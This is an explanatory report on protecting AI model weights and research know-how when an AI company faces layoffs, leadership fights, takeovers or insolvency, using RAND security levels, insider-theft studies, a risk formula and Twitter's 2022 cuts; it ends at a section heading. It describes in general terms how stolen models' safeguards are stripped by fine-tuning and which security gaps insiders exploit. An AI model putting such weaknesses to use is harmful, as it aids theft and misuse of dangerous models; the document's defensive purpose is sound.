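# Keeping AI models and research secure when an AI company is in turmoil

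## What can be lost, to whom, and what counts as instability

Security at an AI company means keeping the files that make up its trained models, and the know-how that went into building them, from people who shouldn't have them. Most of the work is ordinary information security, such as access control and monitoring, which relies on the company being stable. Layoffs, a boardroom fight, a takeover or a bankruptcy end that stability, and within days they can change who has access to the assets, who guards them and who has the right to decide what happens to them. The same pressures can push a company into releasing a model early.

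A widely used vocabulary for the subject comes from RAND, a US non-profit research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers theft of the model files and draws on interviews with 32 experts. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to know-how, drawing on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts. Neither study is about corporate turmoil, so applying them to a company in trouble takes some further reasoning.

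### Model weights

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions of them until the model gives useful answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. They are stored as ordinary files. For a frontier model, meaning one that matches or beats the best of its time, RAND put their size in the terabytes.

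Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of under half a cent for about 750 words. These figures are old, but the gap between them makes the weights worth stealing. Someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, to run the model. An attacker might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

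Anyone with a copy of the weights can also run the model without its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs on the developer's servers, such as filters that screen requests and answers, or monitoring used to ban accounts. These programs are not part of the weights, so whoever runs a copy can leave them out. Even when a developer releases such programs with a public model, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) rates them as trivial to disable for anyone who has the weights.

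Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This safeguard is in the weights, so it travels with the file, but anyone who has the file can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Researchers have tried to make models resist this, but fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the protections, according to the November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says a model is like a helper, and either a company controls your dealings with it or you take it home and do what you like with it.

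This evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, but it applies fairly well to stolen weights. Bengio and colleagues expect similar risks from a stolen closed model, potentially with none of the mitigations that a careful public release would include. One protection that survives copying is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less harmful knowledge for a thief to unlock. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. The developer has to have done this before the theft, and it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

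A company cannot recall a model once someone else has a copy. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can store it or post it elsewhere. A developer can fix a flaw on its own servers overnight but cannot push the fix to copies it does not control. If the model was stolen, the developer may not even know where the copies are. Encrypting the parameters so that a copy runs only with an authorised key has not yet worked at frontier scale, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists tamper-resistant hardware modules for weights as something the field still has to develop. An hour-long lapse during turmoil can therefore do permanent damage, so nearly all the useful security work has to happen before a model is lost.

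### Algorithmic insights

The second, less tangible asset is algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a model's design and training recipe, methods that improve a model after its main training, and techniques that make a finished model run faster. They exclude raw data, model weights and anything already public.

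These techniques account for much of the field's progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who obtained the latest methods could get some of these gains sooner.

Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across source code, design documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of the people who worked on them. A terabyte-scale file of weights also takes time to move, and a network monitor can detect the transfer, whereas a training trick may fit in a few sentences. More valuable insights are not reliably harder to carry away. Participants in the 2026 workshop said that some of the most transformative ideas in the field, such as the attention mechanism behind modern language models, could have leaked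 through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

Stolen weights and stolen insights also differ in what they offer a thief. Anyone with enough hardware can use stolen weights immediately, but they are only one model, and it becomes outdated. Using a stolen insight requires computing power, data and engineers, but a recipient who has them can apply it to every later model. A thief who lacks these resources can still sell the insight to someone who has them. The likely customers for insights are therefore rival developers and states, while the customers for weights include people who could never have trained a model. The two assets also overlap, since weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

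Employees who leave a company can't take the weights with them if access controls work, but they still remember the insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore list former employees as a separate attack route.

### Theft, leak and capture

Theft means deliberately taking weights or insights without being entitled to them. For example, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports that the US Department of Justice charged a Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China. The other cases it describes, at Tesla and Yahoo, are accusations about source code. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights.

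A leak occurs when weights or insights reach people not meant to have them, whether by intent or by accident. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, cases in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and over 30,000 internal messages, because an access token gave overly broad permissions.

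Capture means gaining control over an AI system or its developer, and so over how the system is used. It doesn't require copying anything. Capture can be violent, such as the military takeover of the premises in RAND's list of threats, but it can also be legal.

Misuse of a model is hardest to prevent when the model was acquired legally. Suppose a buyer acquires a struggling developer, perhaps out of insolvency, in a valid sale at a fair price, then strips the safeguards from the developer's best model and rents it out to fraudsters. The buyer was entitled to the weights and the seller meant to hand them over, so nothing was stolen or leaked, but the public is about as badly off as if a criminal gang had broken in and taken them. The misuse may well be illegal, but by then the buyer has the model. Security tools don't help, because the access log shows only authorised users. The closest measure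 in RAND's recommendations is vetting investors and others in positions of influence, a single item at its second-highest security level. Protection has to come mainly from whoever can attach conditions to the sale or block it.

### Who might attack, and what it takes to stop them

RAND's scale of operational capacity ranks attackers by the resources behind an operation, from OC1, a lone amateur, to OC5, a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. A matching scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes the defences that should stop an attacker of the same number. Each security level includes everything in the levels below it. The attacker figures below are from the 2024 study, as reproduced by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, and the defences are a selection from the 2024 benchmarks for weights.

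| Level | Attacker | People, time and budget for one operation | Some of what the matching security level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person with limited security expertise; several days; up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic security training |
| 2 | Professional opportunist | One broadly capable professional; several weeks; up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; a log of all sensitive interactions |
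| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million. An insider has far fewer resources but already has access | Interfaces that make copying hard; approval by more than one person; an insider-threat programme |
| 4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | 100 people; a year; up to $10 million; state resources such as legal cover | Hardware limits on the rate of output; encryption of weights while in use; vetting of investors |
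| 5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 people; years; up to $1 billion; access built up over decades | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, the highest level, than for the lower levels. It describes SL5 as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations, and judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve it. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a leading state.

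The most relevant level for a company in turmoil is OC3, which groups a disgruntled employee with a world-renowned criminal hacking group because RAND judges that defending against either takes a comparable investment. The measures overlap only partly, and the SL3 benchmark combines both sets. A company could therefore have strong defences against outside gangs and weak ones against its own researchers, and a rating of "nearly SL3" would not reveal the difference. The SL2 benchmark leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company at SL2 that announces layoffs is therefore relying on defences that RAND did not design to stop disgruntled employees.

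The leading developers may not be far above that line. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify its report. In ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic responds that countering advanced state-backed threats needs more investment, and OpenAI says it uses multiple layers of protection. In ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, a Hebrew-language account of the same report, former US National Security Council official Brianna Rosen says neither company fully meets level 3. The ynet account also notes that the report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

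The 2024 study's security levels draw on a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. RAND offers the list as a starting point for a company's own threat assessment and expects that other vectors exist. The 2026 study applies the same scheme to insights and lists 44 vectors, six of which apply only to insights. It also sets separate security levels for insights, so a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

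Both studies grade the attacker and treat the defender as fixed, but instability changes the defender. RAND's experts assumed an average technology company with standard protections in working order when they scored how feasible each vector was. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that even an OC1 amateur could exploit several vectors, including exposed credentials and misconfigured systems, because these rely on the defender's human and process failures. If turmoil multiplies such failures, it lowers the skill an attacker needs, whatever security level the company had formally reached.

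### Kinds of instability and the four routes to loss

Corporate instability is a period in which a company's staff, leadership, ownership or solvency is changing fast or in dispute. It includes staff cuts, where the company chooses who leaves and when, and mass departures, where employees decide to leave, sometimes as whole teams and at short notice. In a leadership dispute, rival people or factions claim the right to run the company. A change of control transfers the power to direct the company through a sale, merger, vote or court order. If the company becomes insolvent, meaning it can't pay its debts, an administrator or a court may take over decisions. One of these events often leads to another, as when a failed takeover ends in resignations.

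There are four routes by which any of these could put weights or insights at risk.

The TrojAI report points out that insiders already have legitimate access and can skip the elaborate intrusion that an outsider needs. Most employees have no wish to do harm, but a layoff or a hostile takeover may give more of them a motive. RAND also lists bribery and extortion, which presumably work better on someone who has just lost a salary.

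Access may stay open after it should have been closed, for example through a former employee's account or a key that nobody has changed. Surplus copies of the weights are a less obvious risk, such as a backup, a checkpoint left over from training, or a duplicate that a researcher meant to delete. RAND treats these copies as a separate attack vector because a thief who finds one can avoid the defences around the main copy. When the person who made a copy leaves, the company may no longer know that it exists.

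A company in turmoil may have fewer defenders. SL2 already calls for qualified security staff to be available at all times, and SL3 adds continuous manual monitoring of sensitive interactions. Each measure needs a control owner, a named person responsible for keeping it working, and can lapse unnoticed once that person leaves. Two-person authorisation, which bars anyone from approving or carrying out a sensitive action alone, is especially fragile because if one of only two approvers resigns, either the work stops or somebody waives the rule.

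Authority over the assets may become unclear. A security team can refuse an order to copy the weights only if it knows whose orders count. In a leadership dispute, what counts as theft also becomes less clear, because it depends on who is entitled to what. Urgency makes this worse. RAND describes attackers who deliberately disrupt a critical service, hoping staff will bypass their own defences to restore it. A company in crisis creates the same urgency without an attacker, and that urgency can also rush a decision to release a model.

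The table shows how each kind of instability could open each route. Its entries follow from how the controls work, not from measured rates of theft.

| | More people with a motive | Access left open | Fewer defenders | Unclear authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff cuts | Those dismissed, and those who expect to be next | Many accounts and devices to close on one day | Security staff may be among those cut | Approval lists still name people who have left |
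| Mass departures | Rivals recruit people for what they know | The company learns of exits late | Everyone who understands a system may go together | Controls lose their owners |
| Leadership dispute | Each side wants leverage or evidence | Executives keep broad access while their status is in doubt | The security team may split or freeze | Two people may each claim the right to order a copy or a release |
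| Change of control | Staff may object to the new owner | The buyer's staff and advisers gain access; networks join up | Integration work takes up attention | Old and new owners may give conflicting orders |
| Insolvency | Unpaid staff and contractors | Forgotten copies remain with suppliers | No money for monitoring | Administrator, creditors and court may all have a say |

Not every upheaval weakens security. RAND considers it critical to SL3 to reduce the number of people with authorised access to the weights, and some of its experts wanted that number in the low tens. A company that shrinks in an orderly way, closing each person's access as they leave, could end up with safer weights. The danger is greatest when several safeguards fail at once. A dismissed engineer with a grievance can do little once their account is closed, and even if it stays open, it may do no harm while an analyst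 is watching it. But if the analyst left the same week and no one else is sure they have the authority to close the account, the engineer has a way in.

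## Judging how much turmoil raises the risk

Nobody has published a figure for how often upheaval at AI companies leads to theft. An estimate has to rely on a limited public record, older research about insiders at other kinds of companies, and calculations whose inputs are partly guesses.

### The public record of theft

In December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented. The closest thing to an exception since then is an attack on a healthcare organisation that Google's threat-intelligence unit described in September 2026, as Mitchell (2026) recounts in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*. The attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model, then threatened to release the material unless the victim paid. In a second case, thieves took source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that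 generates media with AI, and also tried extortion. Mitchell does not link either theft to turmoil at the victim. No confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights seems to have become public in 2026.

Distillation, another kind of copying, is common. A developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which it can collect through ordinary customer accounts. Three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese AI firms of doing this on an industrial scale, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. China rejects the accusation. Anthropic alleged that three Chinese labs had held over 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation needs neither an insider nor a copy of the weights, so it doesn't count as weight theft here. It may help explain why so few weight thefts are on record,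 since a rival that can get much of a model's ability by asking it questions has less reason to steal the weights. Turmoil probably affects distillation mainly when a company cuts the staff who look for fraudulent accounts.

The short record of known thefts offers limited reassurance, because thefts can go unnoticed. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* describes a group Google calls UNC6508, which has targeted proprietary AI research. Google traced the group's attacks on North American research organisations back to 2023, and some of the intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year. In one, the group took over an administrator's account and set up email rules that quietly forwarded selected messages. Insiders can also go unnoticed for long periods. Prosecutors alleged that Linwei Ding,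 a Google engineer, uploaded confidential files over roughly a year, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*.

A company may also find a theft and keep quiet about it. In August 2026, US Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security lapses. According to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), both companies answered in part, but neither met the request's standard of transparency. This is one politician's judgment, and it isn't evidence that either company hid a theft of model weights. But if members of Congress struggle to get a full account of incidents they already know about, the public is unlikely to hear about every incident.

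Even a complete record would cover too few companies and years to support firm conclusions. Suppose ten developers have each held weights worth stealing for three years, with no known theft in those 30 company-years. If each company's yearly risk were nearly 10%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no thefts. If only half of all thefts became public, the chance would be the same at a yearly risk of about 19%. Perhaps five of the 30 company-years involved serious upheaval. Even a yearly risk of 45% during upheaval would leave about a one in twenty chance of no thefts in those five. We therefore can't tell from the record whether turmoil leaves the risk unchanged or multiplies it by ten.

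An extortionist has to announce a theft to get paid, and posting weights online makes the loss public, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. A state or rival developer that wants to use a stolen model quietly gives no such signal. The lack of public reports so far is therefore decent evidence against ransom and publication, but poor evidence against espionage.

### When insiders steal

Research on insiders gives a better idea of timing. Much of it comes from the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University, which has collected cases of insider crime since 2002. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) examines 48 thefts of confidential or proprietary information. All of them took place and were prosecuted in the United States, and left enough material to reconstruct what happened.

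In 27 of the cases, the thief acted mainly alone, to take information to a new job or a side business. In the other 21, an ambitious leader planned the theft and worked to widen their access. Of the lone thieves, 41% had signed an agreement covering intellectual property, and three-quarters took material from their own area of responsibility, which access controls alone would not have prevented.

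Expressed dissatisfaction played a part in only a third of the cases with a lone thief. It typically followed a refused request, such as for a raise or promotion, but the threat of layoffs also caused it. A company that watches only its openly unhappy employees would therefore miss many thieves. Another 37% of the lone thieves had no particular plan and took the information in case they ever needed it. This motive seems especially relevant to a company in trouble, where many employees without a grudge have reason to worry about their next job.

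The timing figures come from Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013), in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*. Of 48 insiders who stole intellectual property, over half took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. Moore and colleagues also estimated how the dates of the last confirmed theft before each departure were spread. Based on that estimate, reviewing a leaver's final two months of activity would catch roughly 70% of the thieves.

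That 70% is a preliminary result and probably an upper limit, because it assumes that a reviewer who looks at the right weeks will recognise the theft. The study left the problem of telling theft from ordinary work to later research, and it reported no known case of an organisation trying the method. It also assumed that the main harm comes after the employee has gone. That is reasonable for a customer list, which a company may recover during the employee's notice period, but less so for model weights, because the thief may have passed on a copy within hours and a review six weeks later can only establish that it is gone. For an AI company, the finding supports keeping logs long enough to review a departing employee's last two months, mainly to protect documents and code, but weights need controls that act before a copy leaves the company.

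Applying either study to turmoil is harder still. Both looked only at known thieves, so they show when thieves steal but not what share of departing employees steal. The timing figures would look the same even if nearly everyone who leaves a company were honest. Measuring the effect of layoffs would require comparing companies that cut staff with similar ones that didn't, which a collection of theft cases doesn't allow. Moore and colleagues warned in 2011 that their findings could not be generalised with any confidence. According to SecurityWeek, the psychologist Eric Shaw, who worked on that paper, wrote elsewhere with a co-author, Stock, that being disgruntled does not always lead to theft and that controlled research on who goes on to act did not yet exist. The cases are also more than a decade old, and they leave out thieves who were never caught or whose employers chose not to involve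 the courts.

The kind of departure probably matters too. Someone who resigns to join a competitor chooses the date and can prepare, while someone who loses their job without warning, and their access within the hour, has no final month to plan. A wave of resignations therefore resembles the CERT cases more closely than a sudden layoff does. A layoff rumoured for weeks falls somewhere in between.

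### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged the engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations. According to ITHome's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, the engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to this single charge, which carries up to five years in prison. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

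OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. Employees often used the room to discuss research, product plans and business development. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* notes that the criminal complaint did not explain why the engineer might have wanted the recordings.

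In a filing on 23 November, prosecutors have since alleged that the engineer's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They say that many of these involve possible trade secrets, and that the engineer was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. The engineer denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, and the defence says there are no special or covert ties to its government. OpenAI had concluded that the device was installed about two days before staff found it, but if the filing is right, the recording had been going on for weeks by then.

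None of these accounts connects the alleged recording to a layoff, a takeover or any other upheaval. OpenAI dismissed the engineer on the day of the arrest, so the dismissal cannot have been the motive. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit the engineer for an AI initiative, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. If a court accepts this, the case would loosely fit the CERT pattern of theft around a change of employer. The defence says the engineer was about to start parental leave and was close to gaining US citizenship. Neither version is evidence that instability causes theft.

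### A worked example

Even with so little data, a simple formula can show which changes matter most. Let *N* be the number of people who can reach the weights and *p* the chance that any one of them attempts a theft in a normal year. Turmoil multiplies that chance by *m*, and the period lasts *t* years. The company stops a fraction *d* of attempts. One person's chance of stealing the weights during the period is then *p·m·t·(1 − d)*. If people act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

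1 − (1 − *p·m·t·(1 − d)*)^*N*

The numbers below are illustrative. They are based on the assumption that one person in 10,000 attempts a theft in a normal year, and they cover three months, so *t* is 0.25.

| Situation | People with access (*N*) | Turmoil multiplier (*m*) | Share of attempts stopped (*d*) | Chance of a successful theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 300 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.15% |
| Turmoil, defences hold | 300 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.75% |
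| Turmoil, defences weaken | 300 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.9% |
| Turmoil, defences weaken, access cut | 30 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.19% |

In the third row, turmoil makes attempts five times as likely and raises the share that succeed from 20% to 50%. Together these make a successful theft about twelve times as likely. Cutting access from 300 people to 30 undoes nearly all of the increase. If all 300 kept their access, the company would have to stop 95% of attempts to get the same result, at a time when its security team may be shrinking. A company can shorten an access list in a day, but it has little control over how angry or worried its staff are.

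The least certain input is *p*. If one person in 1,000 attempts a theft each year, the calm figure becomes 1.5% and the figure for turmoil with weaker defences becomes 17%. The formula is therefore much more useful for comparing precautions than for estimating the overall risk. Data could replace some of the guesses. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers confidentially report to regulators how many people have each tier of access, their records of security violations, and statistics from managing insider risk. The access counts would give *N* directly. The other records would at least show whether warning signs had increased, and a test team could estimate *d* by staging thefts.

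The CERT timing figures allow a rough check on the multiplier *m*. If staff stay for three years on average and half of all thefts fall in the thief's last month, a theft is about 35 times as likely in that month as in any earlier one. In calm times, about one person in 36 is in their last month. If a third of the people with access leave over three months, the average rises to one in nine, and attempts become about two and a half times as common. Departures alone would produce a multiplier of 5 only if about three-quarters of the people with access left within those three months. A multiplier of 5 therefore implies either departures on that scale or a stronger motive among those who stay. This assumes that people who lose their jobs steal as readily as people who resign, which nobody has established.

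The formula assumes that each person acts alone, but 21 of the 48 thefts in the 2011 study did not fit the lone pattern. A team that leaves together can pool its access, and two members acting together can defeat two-person authorisation. The formula also uses a single value of *d* throughout, but if monitoring fails for a weekend, every attempt during those two days gets through. Cutting access helps less than the table suggests if the 30 people who keep it are the ones rivals most want to recruit.

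The formula leaves out outside attackers. It gives a risk of zero when nobody is on the access list, even though a hacker could still break in. If outsiders had a 2% chance of breaking in over the same three months, the combined risk in the last row would be about 2.2%, and removing more employees from the list would hardly change it. A company has to estimate the risk from outsiders separately, and turmoil may raise that risk too if unpatched systems and forgotten accounts accumulate.

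The estimated risk is higher for algorithmic insights, because *d* is close to zero for anything people carry in their heads. With 300 people and no turmoil, setting *d* to zero raises the estimate from 0.15% to 0.75%.

### The objection from open-weight models

The theft of a model may matter less if anyone can soon download one nearly as good. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). On these figures, someone who steals a newly released model gains a few months over someone who waits for a free download. Spending heavily to protect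 a year-old model may therefore achieve very little.

The objection is weaker for models that a company has not yet released. Both estimates use released models as the baseline, but companies use their newest models internally first. Delaney and colleagues estimate that this period lasted roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. A thief who took a model at the start of such a period would gain that time on top of Raschka's three months, for a total lead of between four and a half and nine months if open-weight developers keep their present pace.

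In cybersecurity, a lead of that length could do serious harm. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to release it generally, because the model could find and exploit undiscovered software flaws. Anyone who stole it in those months would have had the same ability while the partners were still looking for flaws to fix. Delaney and colleagues also expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, which would make the unreleased models more attractive to steal. The reason to guard an internal model closely is what a thief would gain from it. Delaney and colleagues do not think it is easier to steal than a public model, and think it may be harder.

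Open-weight models also do little to reduce the value of research insights, since published weights don't reveal the full method used to produce them. Insights are probably most valuable to a developer short of computing power. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training a frontier model would take 200,000 Huawei 950 chips and that Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. A technique that halved the computing power needed for training would be very valuable to such a company.

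The gap could also widen. US officials attribute part of China's recent progress to distillation, although nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from it, according to Transformer. If American developers block distillation, open-weight models may fall further behind, and a rival that can no longer distill would have more reason to try stealing. The objection therefore holds for released models that open-weight ones have already matched, and a company short of security staff could reasonably guard those less closely to protect its unreleased weights and current research.

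## Keeping weights protected through staff cuts and reorganisation

A company that plans to cut staff chooses the date itself, so it can get its defences ready first. The work goes in this order:

1. List every copy of the weights.
2. Name an owner and a deputy for each security measure.
3. Exempt the people those measures depend on from the cuts, or replace them before they leave.
4. Reduce the number of people who can read the weights.
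5. Carry out the reorganisation.

The order matters because a company can't assign anyone to guard a copy it has forgotten, or exempt an essential employee from cuts until it knows which measures that employee keeps running. Nobody seems to have compared companies that worked in this order with companies that didn't. The case for this order rests on how the measures work and on what happened at a company that cut staff first and looked for the gaps afterwards.

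### Twitter after the 2022 takeover

Twitter is the best-documented example of what mass cuts do to a security programme, because a US government order already allowed regulators to question its staff. It was a social network rather than an AI developer, so the assets at risk were source code and user data. In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay a $150 million penalty for misleading users about how it used their phone numbers and email addresses, and to run a privacy and security programme that an outside assessor would examine. The programme had to be in place by 22 November, less than four weeks after Elon Musk bought the company on 27 October.

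The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023), a court filing that draws on former executives' testimony. The first layoffs, on 4 November, cut about half the workforce. In mid-November Musk told the remaining employees to confirm in writing that they wanted to stay on "hardcore" terms, and the company treated anyone who didn't reply as having opted out. By 14 December there had been at least five rounds of cuts. Nearly half of the security, governance, risk and compliance team left. The chief privacy officer, the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer resigned within days of the first layoffs. They were the last three members of the committee that kept the company's data practices in line with the government order.

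Lea Kissner, the former security chief, testified that about half of the security programme's measures no longer had a designated owner. Damien Kieran, the former privacy chief, testified that nobody was responsible for about 37% of the privacy measures. Kissner also said the cuts had effectively dismantled some of the protections around product launches and access to data.

The employees who stayed came under pressure to bypass the remaining protections. In December Musk reportedly told staff to give an outside journalist full access to everything at Twitter. Long-serving security employees intervened, and the journalist worked through other people at the company instead of using its systems directly. Seth Wilson, a former director of threat management, received a screenshot of a text message in which Musk ordered immediate access for an executive assistant and said that anyone standing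 in the way should lose their job. In the same month Musk had servers moved between data centres at such short notice that staff could not wipe them first, as company rules required, so they were moved with data still on them. Twitter also launched a paid verification service without its normal security review, and suspended it a day later after reports of impersonation.

Twitter also lost its outside assessor, Ernst & Young. The firm had planned to start work on site in January 2023, but its main contact at Twitter changed six times in two months. It resigned in February, partly because it doubted that anyone at Twitter would be able to vouch for the programme.

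On 24 March 2023 Twitter asked a federal court for a subpoena to make GitHub, a site where programmers share code, identify a user called FreeSpeechEnthusiast who had posted excerpts of Twitter's source code (Twitter, 2023). The Desk (2023) dated the account to 3 January, and Silicon UK reported that its only contribution came early that month. The code may therefore have been public for about eleven weeks before GitHub removed it. *Elon Musk is hunting for the leaker who published Twitter's source code* (Pringle, 2023) cites a New York Times report in which two people briefed on the internal investigation said Twitter's executives believed the person responsible had left the company after the takeover. Around 75% of the staff had left by then, so this did little to narrow the search. The court granted the subpoena, but the poster's identity doesn't seem to have become public.

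The ownership figures come from two executives who had resigned, in a filing by the company's opponent, and they describe the first weeks after the cuts. The company, now called X Corp., argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency enforcing the order, was pursuing Musk personally and had sent 17 demand letters since the takeover. It also cited testimony from David Roque, a partner at Ernst & Young, that he felt the agency was trying to influence the assessment before it began. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023) rejected the company's motion on a purely legal point, so it did not settle whose account was right. But Roque also testified that departures had left security measures without owners, and that the gaps were still apparent in January 2023. Because the company relied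 on him as a witness, this testimony is good support for the executives' account.

The leak is much weaker evidence about the missing owners. If a former employee did post the code, they may have copied it months earlier, while they were still allowed to read it. The programme may also have recovered since. In May 2026 X asked the FTC to modify or set aside the order, according to CyberInsider. The EFF, a digital rights group that opposes the request along with 14 others, quotes the company as telling the agency that it had built an entirely new programme with new staff.

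### Finding every copy

An inventory of the weights should record where each copy is, who can read it, who holds its decryption key, why it exists and when the company will delete it. The search for copies has to cover training clusters, backups, cloud accounts, researchers' own storage and any partner that hosts the model. Weight files are unusually large, so a scan by file size finds most of them. The scan should allow for compressed copies, which may be less than a tenth of the original size. The company can then delete the copies that serve no purpose, once its lawyers have confirmed that no legal case requires them.

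Two teams searching separately for copies of the weights can estimate how many they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 copies, the other finds 18, and 15 appear on both lists. The second team found 15 of the first team's 20, or three-quarters, so its own 18 are probably about three-quarters of the total. That suggests 24 copies, of which the teams have found 23. If only 9 appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 40, with 11 still missing. Some copies are harder for everyone to find, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate.

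An AI developer that hurried out of a data centre to save rent could easily repeat Twitter's server move, except that some of the disks might hold training checkpoints. Without an inventory, nobody would know which ones did, and staff working to a deadline would probably ship or sell them all.

### The control register

A control register lists each security measure with its control owner and a deputy. It should also describe how the measure could lapse without anyone noticing, and how to test it. A few entries might look like this:

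| Measure | What the owner does | How it could lapse unnoticed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access list for the weights | Approves additions and removes names | People change teams and keep their access | Compare the list with current jobs |
| Two-person authorisation | Keeps enough approvers in post | An approver leaves and colleagues share a login | Request a copy with only one approval |
| Egress limit | Sets the cap and approves any change | An engineer raises it for an urgent transfer and forgets to lower it | Send harmless data faster than the cap allows |
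| Monitoring | Makes sure someone reads the alerts | Alerts go to an employee who has left | Trigger an alert and time the response |
| Encryption keys | Renews keys and records who holds them | The last person with a key resigns | Have the deputy unlock a test file |

Giving each security measure a deputy as well as an owner makes it much less likely that layoffs will leave nobody to run it. About half of Twitter's staff left in the first layoffs, and about half of its security measures were left without an owner, which is roughly what one would expect if each measure depended on a single person. If each measure also had a deputy who was as likely to leave as the owner, and the two left independently, only about a quarter of the measures would lose both people. In practice close colleagues often leave together, so the deputy should come from a different team. The deputy should also have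 run the measure alone for a few days, because someone who has never done the work may not be able to take it over.

A register can name an owner for every measure and still fail if that owner has no time for the work. After both chiefs had left, Wilson asked whom to tell about security incidents. Musk answered that he was "the single person responsible" and that reports should come straight to him. This made him the owner of every measure, but one person running a whole company can't also read the alerts and check the access lists, and he had no deputy to do it when he was busy.

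### Keeping the people the measures depend on

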